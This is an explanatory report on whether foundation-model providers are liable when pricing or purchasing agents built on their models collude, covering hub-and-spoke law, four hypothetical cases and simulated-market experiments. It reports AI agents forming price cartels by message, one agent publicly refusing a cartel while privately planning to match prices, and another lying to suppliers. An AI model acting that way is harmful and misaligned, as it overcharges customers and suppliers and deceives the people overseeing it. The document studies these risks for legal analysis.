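# Foundation model providers as hubs: liability when agents built on one model coordinate against third parties

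## One model, many firms and a harmed outsider: the question and its terms

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which many firms build their own products and agents. The provider is the company that trains the model and supplies access to it, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. An agent is software that uses the model to pursue a goal with little human supervision. It might set a shop's prices, bid in an auction or buy from suppliers. Rival firms increasingly hand such decisions to agents, and some of these firms use the same model. If their agents act together, customers may pay more, or suppliers and workers may earn less. The provider is then the one company connected to every firm involved. Whether that connection makes the provider responsible is unsettled in competition law.

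Staff at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) as a background note for a meeting of competition authorities. They expected a greater risk of collusion where firms use the same pricing software or "rely on a common model provider". It is less clear how often rivals share a model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, points out that pricing tools come from different vendors, who build on different foundation models, so a hardware store and the competitor across the street may well depend on different providers.

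### From the provider to the person who pays

The chain starts when a provider decides whether to keep a model for its own products or open it to outside developers, and how much access to give them. Commonly, a developer's software sends text to the provider's servers and receives the model's reply. Some providers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so anyone can run it on their own machines.

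An application vendor may come next. It builds a product, such as a pricing tool, on the model and sells it to other firms. Vendors often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data from one industry or firm. The deployer is the firm, such as a hotel or supermarket chain, that runs the agent for its own business. Some deployers build on the model directly, without a vendor. The third party is the guest, shopper or supplier who deals with the deployer. The third party has no contract with the vendor or the provider covering that transaction, and usually does not know that a model was used to help set the price.

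A deployer sees its own costs, its own sales and the instructions it gave its agent, plus whatever its rivals make public. An application vendor that hosts its own tool can see the confidential figures of all its customers, who may compete with one another. Data pooling occurs when the vendor uses one competitor's confidential data to produce recommendations for another.

The third party sees only a price, while the information that reaches the provider depends on the set-up. In Lee's experiment, language models set prices for four simulated firms. Every request to a model contained the firm's instructions, the agent's latest plan and a table of up to twenty past rounds, with all four firms' prices and the firm's own sales and profit. A provider that served four real competitors this way would receive the private profit figures of the whole market, but in four separate streams that it might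 never combine. The requests would come from four accounts, or from a single vendor's account that does not name the deployers, and contracts may restrict which of the provider's staff can read them. A provider that has published its weights receives nothing from firms that run the model on their own hardware.

### The legal minimum

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the *Treaty on the functioning of the European Union*, in its 2020 text, prohibits agreements between undertakings (roughly, businesses), decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Both provisions require some form of joint conduct, so neither covers a firm that decides alone. This requirement is difficult to apply to agents because the firms behind them may never have been in contact.

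A price-fixing agreement can be written, verbal or inferred from conduct, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). American courts look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", phrases that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), a ruling on hotel-pricing software. EU law goes a little further. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), firms engage in a concerted practice when they "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition" and then act on it in the market. If one firm discloses its pricing plans at a meeting and its rivals do not object, Article 101 probably applies to all of them, even though none of them agreed to raise prices.

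Tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level by adjusting to each other without an agreement, falls outside both laws. For example, the owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can read each other's signs. Each knows that the other would match a price cut within the hour, so neither cuts. Drivers pay about as much as they would if the owners had met and fixed the price, but each owner has only responded sensibly to the other's posted price.

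Because lawful and unlawful conduct can produce identical prices, a plaintiff who has no direct evidence of an agreement must show parallel behaviour and additional circumstances, called plus factors. The Third Circuit named three types: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, motive and apparent conduct against interest may prove little, since the two petrol stations show both.

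Under American law, the court must find both joint conduct and an unreasonable restraint of trade. It usually applies the rule of reason, studying the market and weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds of agreement do harm so reliably that courts treat them as illegal per se, without this inquiry. The standard example is price-fixing among competitors, where it is no defence that the fixed prices were reasonable. EU law draws a comparable line between restrictions "by object", where the authority need not prove any effect on the market, and restrictions by effect. It leaves the weighing of benefits to a separate step under Article 101(3), and in its guidelines the Commission rejects a "rule of reason" at the earlier step.

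Competitors can also reach an agreement through an intermediary. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC, once asked whether it would be all right for "a guy named Bob" to collect confidential pricing strategies from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge. If the firms are petrol stations, Bob is the hub and the stations are the spokes. Each station's arrangement with Bob is, taken alone, a contract between a business and its consultant. The rim is a further agreement among the stations, in which each follows Bob's price on the understanding that the others will too. The stations have fixed prices through Bob only if there is a rim. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and the per se rule can apply to it.

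The Third Circuit judges quoted Ohlhausen with approval. On the other side, the International Center for Law & Economics gave them the example of several petrol stations that use Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The judges accepted the warning against penalising a whole industry for using the same software, although they thought the hotel software, as the plaintiffs described it, did much more than a spreadsheet. Like Excel, a foundation model is a general tool that each firm can use separately for its own ends. But every firm's figures may pass through one company's servers, as they passed through Bob's hands, and that company's training choices affect the model's answers.

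### Three things people call coordination

People who report that agents "coordinated" may mean that the agents made an agreement by exchanging messages. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, runs a simulation in which agents manage competing vending machines. Futurism reported in February 2026 that in one run Anthropic's model Claude formed a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. In a later run, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. These models come from three different providers, so this kind of coordination evidently requires a communication channel but not a shared model.

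They may instead mean tacit collusion by software, in which agents adjust to each other without exchanging messages. Lee's agents had no way to communicate and saw only past prices and their own results. Even so, when all four firms used the same small Claude model, they captured 79 percent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. Prompers, Ford and colleagues accept in *Agentic AI* (2026), a note for the law firm Linklaters, that purely parallel conduct like this is not itself unlawful, and they expect enforcers to struggle to distinguish it from illegal signalling.

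The remaining possibility is correlated behaviour, in which agents make similar decisions because they share a model, without contact or strategy between them. For example, two landlords' agents might read that a factory will open nearby and both raise the rent by six percent because their shared model produces the same inference. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports forecasting experiments in which the errors of agents on the same language model had a correlation of 0.68, against 0.40 for agents on different models. Ten same-model agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises work by Bommasani and colleagues, who found the same individuals getting the same decision from models that different organisations had deployed independently.

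Correlated behaviour is easy to confuse with tacit collusion because the two may look the same on a graph of prices. They differ in how an agent would act if its rivals changed. A tacitly colluding agent keeps its price up because it expects rivals to respond to a cut, so it would act differently if they stopped responding. The behaviour of the landlords' agents was only correlated, because they would have asked for the same six percent whatever the landlord next door charged.

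Lawyers also often sort the field by how much the humans decide. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, uses four categories from the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke. In the "messenger" category, people collude and use agents to carry out their plan. In "hub and spoke", competitors delegate decisions to a common tool. A "predictable agent" follows its owner's instruction to react to rivals' prices, and a "digital eye" arrives at collusion on its own while pursuing a goal such as profit. The firm doubts that existing competition law covers predictable agents or digital eyes unless the agents communicate directly.

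### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases, all involving one provider, put these distinctions to work.

In the pooled-data case, six hotels in a seaside resort subscribe to one pricing application, which a vendor has built on the provider's model. Each hotel's booking system continuously sends the application its current, nonpublic rates and occupancy. The application uses data from all six hotels to recommend a nightly rate to each, and the hotels accept nine recommendations in ten. The average rate guests pay rises from $150 to $180, while more rooms stand empty. The provider has a contract with the vendor but not with the hotels. The pattern, including the 90 percent acceptance rate, comes from the allegations against Atlantic City casino-hotels and their software vendor in *Cornish-Adebiyi*. The Third Circuit assumed those allegations were true when deciding whether the suit could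 proceed.

In the separate-deployments case, four online shops sell light bulbs, and each runs its own pricing agent on the model through its own account, with no vendor in between. The shops share no data and the agents exchange no messages, but each agent can see the prices on the other shops' websites. A bulb costs a shop $1.00. Under the benchmarks from Lee's simulated market, the competitive price would be $1.33 and a monopolist would charge $2.05. The price settles at $1.80, so shoppers pay 47 cents more per bulb than the competitive price. Nobody can tell from the prices alone whether the agents are adjusting to one another or just reasoning alike.

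In the messaging case, the firms are buying instead of selling. Three supermarket chains take most of the milk that a regional dairy produces, and each uses a purchasing agent built on the same model. The dairy asks for an eight percent price rise. The agents message one another on a wholesale marketplace and agree to reject any rise above two percent. Each then turns the dairy down separately, which leaves the dairy and the farmers it pays worse off. No employee of any chain told an agent to contact a rival.

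Agreements of this kind are as suspect among buyers as among sellers. The FTC considers it price fixing when competing purchasers agree on the prices they will pay. The European Commission treats a buyer cartel as a restriction by object, so purchasers who deal individually with a supplier may not first settle the terms between themselves. It matters that the chains' agents agreed on a price, because the Commission is more lenient towards buyers who jointly stop purchasing from a supplier over, for instance, working conditions.

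The notice case has the same facts as the separate-deployments case or the messaging case, except that the provider learns of the coordination. The dairy's lawyers obtain the agents' messages and send them to the provider with dates and the names of the three chains. In the light bulb example, a consumer group instead sends eight months of price records and an economist's analysis of how the four agents respond to one another. In both examples the evidence is credible, and the provider's staff can identify the accounts. The provider acknowledges the letter but keeps serving the firms for another six months, while the dairy or the shoppers continue to lose money.

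### Three meanings of "responsible"

A party can be responsible in the sense of having caused the harm. The natural test is whether a different model would have changed the outcome, and it may have. In Lee's experiment, the Claude markets captured some of the monopoly gain, while markets of four small GPT agents captured none. The same test also applies to the deployers, who chose the model and told it to maximise profit, so several parties can each have caused the same high price.

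A party is legally liable only if it has broken a rule or if a rule makes it answer for somebody else's breach. For deployers, the starting point is fairly firm. The Commission, in a passage that Prompers and colleagues quote, compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's "direction or control", so the firm cannot blame the software. For vendors and providers, the possible grounds are more scattered. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports one law firm's list, which includes agency law, product liability, negligence, contracts and new statutes. One of those statutes, California's AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. It prevents a defendant that built, altered or used an AI system from pleading that the harm was the system's own doing, but a plaintiff still has to find a ground for the claim.

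Lastly, a party may be responsible because it ought to prevent the harm, whoever caused it and whatever the law now provides. The relevant facts are what the party could foresee and control. The OECD has recommended that authorities ask whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's collusive behaviour, and the same question applies to a provider. No light-bulb shop can read the instructions another shop gives its agent. The provider might be able to compare all four shops' instructions, but only by looking into its customers' business.

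These meanings can lead to different answers in a single case. The light-bulb provider may have contributed to the $1.80 price and be better placed than anyone to notice the pattern, yet neither it nor any of the four shops has made an agreement that counts under Section 1. In the messaging case, the chains face a serious claim from the dairy even though their managers knew nothing of the messages, while the provider's legal position is much less clear.

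## Whether agents on the same model collude

In the separate-deployments case, four light-bulb shops on one model end up charging $1.80 without any contact. Researchers have tested whether this can happen by having language models run simulated shops. In a 2024 study whose design others followed, Fish and colleagues told two GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit over 300 rounds. According to Lee's summary, prices rose above the competitive level without communication, and the size of the increase varied with seemingly harmless wording in the instructions.

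Both of those agents ran on the same model, so the experiment could not show whether sharing a model made a difference. Lee's experiment, run in September 2026 and published in October, compares markets where every firm uses the same model with markets that have a mix of models across firms.

### A market with four sellers

Each of Lee's four firms sells one product that costs it 1.00 to supply. In every round all four choose a price at the same moment. The units are arbitrary, so suppose they are dollars and that 1,000 shoppers arrive each round. The share of shoppers who buy from firm i, at price pᵢ, is:

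share of firm i = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₃)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₄)/0.25) + 1]

A firm that lowers its price increases the numerator and takes shoppers from its rivals. The 1 at the end represents buying nothing, which more shoppers do as prices rise.

If each firm picks its most profitable price given what the others charge, all four charge $1.33. At this competitive benchmark, each firm sells 246 units and earns about $82 a round. Someone who owned all four firms would charge $2.05. Each firm would then sell only 191 units but earn $201.

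At $2.05, however, each firm is tempted to cheat. If one firm cuts its price to $1.50 while the other three keep theirs, it sells 684 units and earns $342, a gain of $141 for that round, and each rival's profit drops to about $79. If the rivals then go back to $1.33 for good, the firm that cut its price will earn roughly $120 less per round than it did before the cut, so two rounds of retaliation wipe out the gain. The high price can last if the firms fear that response, or if none of them tries a cut.

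Lee scores each market with a collusion index:

Δ = (average profit per firm − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit index of 0 means the firms earned what they would under competition, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopolist. Four Claude agents scored 0.79, which means they captured 79 percent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits.

The agents knew their cost, the number of firms and the price limits, but not the demand formula. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention rivals' strategies. An agent's only memory was the table of past rounds, plus a plan and a lesson of at most forty words each that it had written the round before. Lee tested eleven kinds of market. Four used a single model, six had two models running two firms each, and one had a different model in every firm. Lee ran each kind twenty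 times for 200 rounds and took the results from the last fifty rounds of each run.

The experiment's main limitation is that Lee used each provider's cheapest model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's flash model) and switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum. A retailer with millions at stake could easily afford a stronger model and let it reason before setting a price. Such a model might be better at sustaining a high price or spotting when a price cut would be profitable.

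### Results with one model and with several

| Models running the four firms | Average price | Share of monopoly gain | Runs near monopoly profit (of 20) | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | $1.91 | 79% | 17 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | $2.29 | 72% | 16 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% | 5 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | $2.62 | −15% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 19 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 14 | 14 |
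| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | $2.06 | 35% | 6 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 5 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | $1.55 | −4% | 6 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | $1.55 | −11% | 4 | 2 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 3 | 5 |

The all-Claude markets usually settled on a single price between $1.75 and $2.25 within fifteen rounds and stayed there. Most all-Gemini markets did much the same, but in four runs the agents stayed at $3.00, the price they had all opened with. So few shoppers bought at $3.00 that each firm earned less than half of its competitive profit. The agents nevertheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The DeepSeek average combines two different outcomes. Half the runs ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled between $1.60 and $2.20.

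Outsiders can be harmed even when the collusion index is low. The all-GPT markets had the highest average price of the eleven markets, but the firms gained nothing from their high prices. In fourteen of the twenty runs, prices drifted to around $3.00, well above the monopoly level, and shoppers stopped buying. In two others, prices fell below cost. Lee estimates that shoppers in the all-Gemini markets, and probably in the all-GPT markets too, fared worse than they would have under a monopolist.

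It is debatable whether the high prices in the Claude and Gemini markets amount to tacit collusion or only to correlated behaviour. The opening prices look more like correlation, because every Claude agent opened at exactly $2.50 and every Gemini agent at exactly $3.00, in all 220 appearances of each, before any firm had seen what the others would do. The agents then reacted to one another for about thirty rounds, with agents on both models answering roughly half of all new undercuts with a cut of their own. After that, Claude agents responded to only 18 percent of new undercuts and Gemini agents to 22 percent. A late undercut would therefore usually have gone unanswered, and prices seem to have stayed high largely because few agents tried one.

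The agents' notes are some evidence that they acted strategically. Some form of "collude" or "collusion" appeared in more than a fifth of the notes by Claude and Gemini agents, and in one in a thousand of those by GPT agents. A plaintiff's lawyer would want to see these notes, but Lee treats them only as description, because the reasons a model writes down may not match the computation that produced its price.

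Mixing models did not, on average, restore competition, even though agents should find it harder to predict a rival built on a different model. The mixed markets captured 31 percent of the monopoly gain and the single-model markets 40 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were mixed mattered more. Putting two Gemini firms alongside two DeepSeek firms raised the market's share of the monopoly gain to 73 percent, three times the figure for DeepSeek alone. Gemini starts at the highest price and stops cutting at a higher price than any other model, and most of the models paired with it settle near that price.

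Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the single-model average, and even that result held on only one of two statistical tests after Lee corrected for making seven comparisons. The other differences form a plausible pattern, but each is weak on its own. Lee also cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of firms chose quantities instead of prices. There, too, pairs using models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs using the same model.

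The firms that pushed the price up profited less than their rivals. In the Gemini and DeepSeek markets, the Gemini firms charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms $1.79. With that six-cent difference, about a quarter of the monopoly gain went from the Gemini firms to the DeepSeek firms, and the gap persisted because Gemini agents seldom responded to being undercut in the later rounds. Lee warns that a liability rule aimed at the firm that led the price up would penalize the one that gained least, while a rule aimed at the biggest winner could penalize a firm that never raised its price. The provider's position is even odder, since the main beneficiaries of Gemini's high prices were customers of another provider.

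### What makes the high price collapse

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked for conditions that break this kind of pricing. They began with a simple model of two sellers. Each seller weighs the profit from a cut now against the profit it will lose once its rival retaliates. How much that loss matters depends on the seller's patience, written δ, which is the value it puts on a dollar earned next round compared with a dollar earned now. Sellers can sustain the high price only if each has:

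δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

D is a seller's profit in the round when it cheats, C is its profit when everyone cooperates, and N is its profit under competition. With the four-firm figures above, D is $342, C is $201 and N is $82, so the threshold is 141 ÷ 260, or 0.54. A firm that values a dollar of profit next round at less than 54 cents today does better by cheating.

Data access enters through the chance, ρ, that a rival notices the cut. The threshold then becomes:

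δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − C + ρ(C − N))

If rivals notice only half of all price cuts, the same figures give a threshold of 141 ÷ 201, or 0.70. Cheating is safer when rivals cannot see it, so firms need more patience to resist. In both versions, the high price fails if even one seller falls short of its threshold.

To test these predictions, Keppo and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. For two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. Two patient agents, whose prompts set δ at 0.95, settled at $1.80, or 22 percent above the competitive price. Two agents told to care only about the current round settled at $1.47, as the theory predicts. Pairs with one agent of each type reached $1.62. When both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's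 past prices, the average price was $1.58.

The number of sellers also mattered, though its effect was not linear. Three patient agents took longer to settle than two but ended up at $2.00, the price a monopolist selling three products would charge under this demand formula. Four climbed much more slowly and reached $1.63. Five did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and their lowest price at the end averaged $1.51.

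Keppo and colleagues report these last two figures as rises of only 11 and 3 percent, but they measure every market against the two-seller competitive price. Competition among four sellers would push the price lower, to the $1.33 that Lee calculates with the same formula and parameters. Measured from $1.33, the four agents' price was 42 percent of the way up to the monopoly level, compared with 73 percent for two agents. Collusion was therefore considerably weaker with four sellers, but it did not disappear. Lee's four Claude agents got 80 percent of the way, so the number of sellers needed to bring prices down probably differs from model to model.

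Differences between the agents did not always keep prices down either. When Keppo and colleagues set the language model against a Q-learning agent, a much simpler program that learns by trial and error, their pricing never settled and stayed within 8 percent of the competitive level. But when they paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the price was 21 percent above that level, almost as high as with two large models. The smaller model followed the larger one, much as DeepSeek followed Gemini in Lee's markets.

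Several of these conditions are under the deployer's control. A shop that tells its agent to hit this month's target gets a less patient agent than one that asks for long-run profit. The tone of the instructions can also matter. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025), software engineers at Walmart and PayPal writing in a personal capacity, had two Gemini agents choose how much of two products to make. With instructions about efficiency, each agent took over one product within two rounds and left the other to its rival. With instructions about dominating the market and undercutting the competitor, the agents had only partly divided the products by the fifth round. The test was small and lasted ten rounds, but the agents divided the market faster under the blander prompt, which a cautious company would be more likely to write.

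Application vendors also have some influence over whether agents collude. A tool that gives every subscriber the same view of rivals' prices removes the unequal access that lowered the price to $1.58. The six hotels in the pooled-data case have such a tool.

All of this evidence comes from simulations. Keppo and colleagues note that firms started using language models for pricing so recently that no large-scale public data exists yet. The closest field evidence concerns older pricing software. Assad and colleagues, whose work Lee cites, studied German petrol stations and found that in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted the software, but not after only one did.

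### When agents can send messages

The agents in the messaging case can write to one another, and experiments suggest that many models will use such a channel to propose a cartel without being told to. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes eight-round auctions in which language models played three buyers and three sellers. The agents were told to maximise their profit and could send messages. In one game, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote to its fellow sellers, "We must stay firm and not undercut." Other agents set up rotas for who would win each round.

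A separate model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored each game for illegality on a ten-point scale. The share of games that scored seven or more ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4, both from xAI. Reasoning may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, reached 71 percent, while its V3 model reached 26 percent. If so, Lee's results with minimal reasoning may understate what the models would do at higher reasoning settings. But a small Grok model at a high reasoning setting reached only 30 percent.

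These percentages are rough, partly because the judge, o3, was also one of the thirteen models tested. It also counted some conduct that is hardly a cartel, such as a seller and a buyer privately agreeing on matching offers, which may break the rules of a sealed auction but is otherwise an ordinary deal. The logged examples mostly involve sellers, so they are weaker evidence for the messaging case, in which the supermarket chains' agents conspire as buyers.

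Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation gives agents more time and a more realistic business. In the February 2026 run in which the price of water rose to $3, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against an older Claude model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to the business magazine Inc. The unofficial site Claude World says that Opus 4.6 recruited all three into an agreement that also priced standard items at $2.50. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one partner. Inc. quotes a message in which Opus 4.6 described coordinating with GPT-5.2, so the cartel included at least one agent from a rival provider.

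Later models sometimes worded their messages more carefully. NeuronFeed reports that during tests of Claude Fable 5, an agent turned down a cartel invitation, writing "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An investigator who had only the messages would see a refusal. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed price floors and a division of products anyway. Opus 5 was also an unreliable partner, breaking eleven truces across its runs, compared with two for the GPT agent and one for Kimi.

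### What the shared model contributes

The experiments do not support the simplest version of the hub theory, that rivals collude because they share a model. Agents on different models also colluded. Lee's most collusive market combined Gemini and Claude, and the vending-machine cartel included agents from different providers. Sharing a model did not always lead to collusion either, since half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended up close to competitive prices. A provider that serves every firm in a market may have little effect on the price, while one that serves only two of the four firms, as Google did in the Gemini and DeepSeek markets, may raise it for everyone.

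There is better evidence that the tendency to collude is specific to a model rather than shared across a provider's range. GPT-5 nano could not settle on any price in Lee's markets, but when Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with the larger GPT-5 mini, they found broadly the same collusive pattern as with DeepSeek.

The tendency to collude changed substantially across successive Claude models within a few months. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that Fable 5 reversed this decline, forming cartels in nine of twelve runs of the company's internal business simulations, against four of twelve for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this did not fully account for the difference.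 In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its multi-agent games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers.

The comparison is imperfect because the rival models changed between tests and only four games included Opus 5.5. Still, a drop from six games out of six to none of four is hard to attribute to chance or to the change in rivals. A deployer that moved its agent from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 might see the cartel proposals stop without changing its own instructions. Only the provider decides how to train each version, so it has at least some control over whether its customers' agents collude. Providers also know about the problem. *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, August 2026) reported that an Anthropic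 experiment on cooperation between agents had led to price coordination and sabotage.

Even if a provider controls the tendency, anyone who claims that its model caused a particular overcharge must say which models the shops would otherwise have used. Suppose the four light-bulb shops all use Claude and behave like Lee's agents, with an average price of $1.91. If two of the shops had used DeepSeek instead, the average would have been $1.56. If those two had used Gemini, it would have been $2.08. With a different model in every shop, it would have been $1.41.

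## How a shared model links decisions without any collusion

The agents in Lee's markets could watch one another's prices. But agents built on the same model can cost an outsider money even if none of them sees what the others do, because they tend to make the same choice at the same time.

### Matching bids in an auction

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect of a shared model with an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose two antique dealers bid for a clock each week, and each dealer's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. If the bids are independent, the higher one averages $66.67, because a low bid from one dealer often meets a higher bid from the other. If both dealers use the same model and it gives them identical bids, a higher bid never makes up for a low one, and the winning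 bid averages $50, a quarter less.

Each dealer's own record looks the same in both situations, with bids spread evenly from $0 to $100, so a regulator who audits the dealers one at a time will find nothing unusual. The dealers do not need a strategy. A dealer who knew that the other's bid always matched could offer a dollar more and win nearly every clock. Taking turns to bid aggressively would be worse for the dealers than bidding independently. If one bid high whenever the other bid low, and each kept the same overall spread, the seller would receive $75 on average.

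Matching bids can also hurt the bidders. Suppose each dealer values a clock at $100, and a collector always bids $90. The dealers win only if at least one bids more than $90, which happens in 19 percent of auctions with independent bids and 10 percent with identical ones. The seller's average revenue falls from $90.97 to $90.50, and the dealers' combined profit falls from 93 cents to 50 cents. This example depends on the collector's bid never varying. When Xu and colleagues simulated outside bidders whose bids varied, matching raised the group's profit in every configuration they checked.

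### How closely real models' bids match

Xu and colleagues tested whether models produce this pattern by having 20 models from 19 developers bid on simulated orders. They made 60 agents by giving each model three different prompts, as if three firms had written their own instructions. Every agent bid on the same 200 orders.

Two agents may both bid high on an order for a good reason, such as the order's size. Xu and colleagues therefore predicted each bid from six features of the order, including its size, its urgency and the number of competing bidders. The residual is the actual bid minus the predicted one. If the predicted bid is $60 and the agent bids $63, the residual is $3. A residual correlation above zero means that two agents tend to overshoot or undershoot their predicted bids on the same orders.

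The correlation was 0.053 between agents on the same model and 0.0001 between agents on different models. The same-model correlation is tiny but probably not due to chance, since its 95 percent interval is 0.030 to 0.078. In the clock auction, the dealers' bids would have a correlation of 0.053 if they matched in 5.3 percent of auctions and were independent in the rest. The seller would then lose 88 cents per clock on average, compared with $16.67 if every bid matched. Xu and colleagues treat the experiment as evidence that the link exists, not as an estimate of the money at stake.

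The size of the link also depended on the model and method. Averages for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to 0.17. When Xu and colleagues controlled for only two order features, the same-model correlation was 0.110, so about half of that apparent link came from agents responding to the same facts about an order. Many of the models were small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and a firm choosing a bidding agent in late 2026 would probably use a much stronger one.

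These results come from a sampling temperature of 0.3. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. At zero, a model nearly always picks its likeliest next word, and at higher settings it varies more. Xu and colleagues tried five temperatures:

| Temperature | Correlation, same model | 95% interval | Correlation, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | 0.006 |
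| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the decline is statistically significant. Its abstract gives a p-value of 0.002, while its list of contributions describes the trend as falling short of conventional significance. The appendix explains that a test ranking only the five averages gives 0.083, while one using every same-model pair at every temperature gives 0.002. The second test uses far more of the data, so the decline is probably real. However, the interval excludes zero only at temperature 0.3, and there is practically no link from 0.6 upwards.

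### Links between different providers' models

On questions that have a right answer, models from different providers often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different providers.

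Sharing a provider sometimes strengthens the link. Kim and colleagues found that it did. In the forecasting experiments mentioned earlier, agents on the same model also made more similar errors than agents on different models. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates, found no detectable difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

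Xu and colleagues suggest that forecasts correlate because all competent models approach the same correct answer, whereas bidding has no correct answer, so each model's quirks can affect its bids more. Convergence on the correct answer cannot be the whole explanation, since these studies measured errors. Similar training text may also lead models to make similar mistakes.

This matters for the two landlords whose agents both raised the rent on news of a factory. Judging how much a factory will increase demand is a kind of forecasting, so agents built on two different providers' models might well have chosen similar increases. If so, the tenants would have paid about the same without a shared model, and it would be hard to blame the provider for the rise.

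### Retraining on customers' results

A weak link could become more harmful if the provider retrained the model on what its customers earned. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, study two sellers who ask the same model in every round whether to charge a high or a low price, and then follow its advice. The sellers' profits depend on a number r, between 1 and 2, that measures how attractive the high price is. If both charge high, each earns 2r. If both charge low, each earns 2. If they differ, the low-priced seller earns 2 + r and the other earns r. With r at 1.5, a seller's profit is:

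| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

A seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does. Two sellers who understood this and decided separately would both charge the low price and earn 2 each.

In each round, the model is in a hidden high-price or low-price mode that is the same for both sellers. The probability of the high-price mode is the model's propensity, θ. Each seller's recommendation matches the mode with probability ρ, the output fidelity. At a fidelity of 0.5 the advice is a coin toss, and at 1 both sellers always receive the same advice. Sellers who sometimes ignore the advice lower the effective fidelity.

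After a batch of rounds, the provider compares what sellers earned after high-price advice with what they earned after low-price advice. It then retrains the model towards the advice that earned more. Suppose the model starts with a propensity of 0.5. At a fidelity of 0.85, sellers advised to price high earn 2.62 on average and those advised to price low earn 2.38, so retraining raises the propensity. At a fidelity of 0.70, the averages are 2.37 and 2.63, so retraining lowers it.

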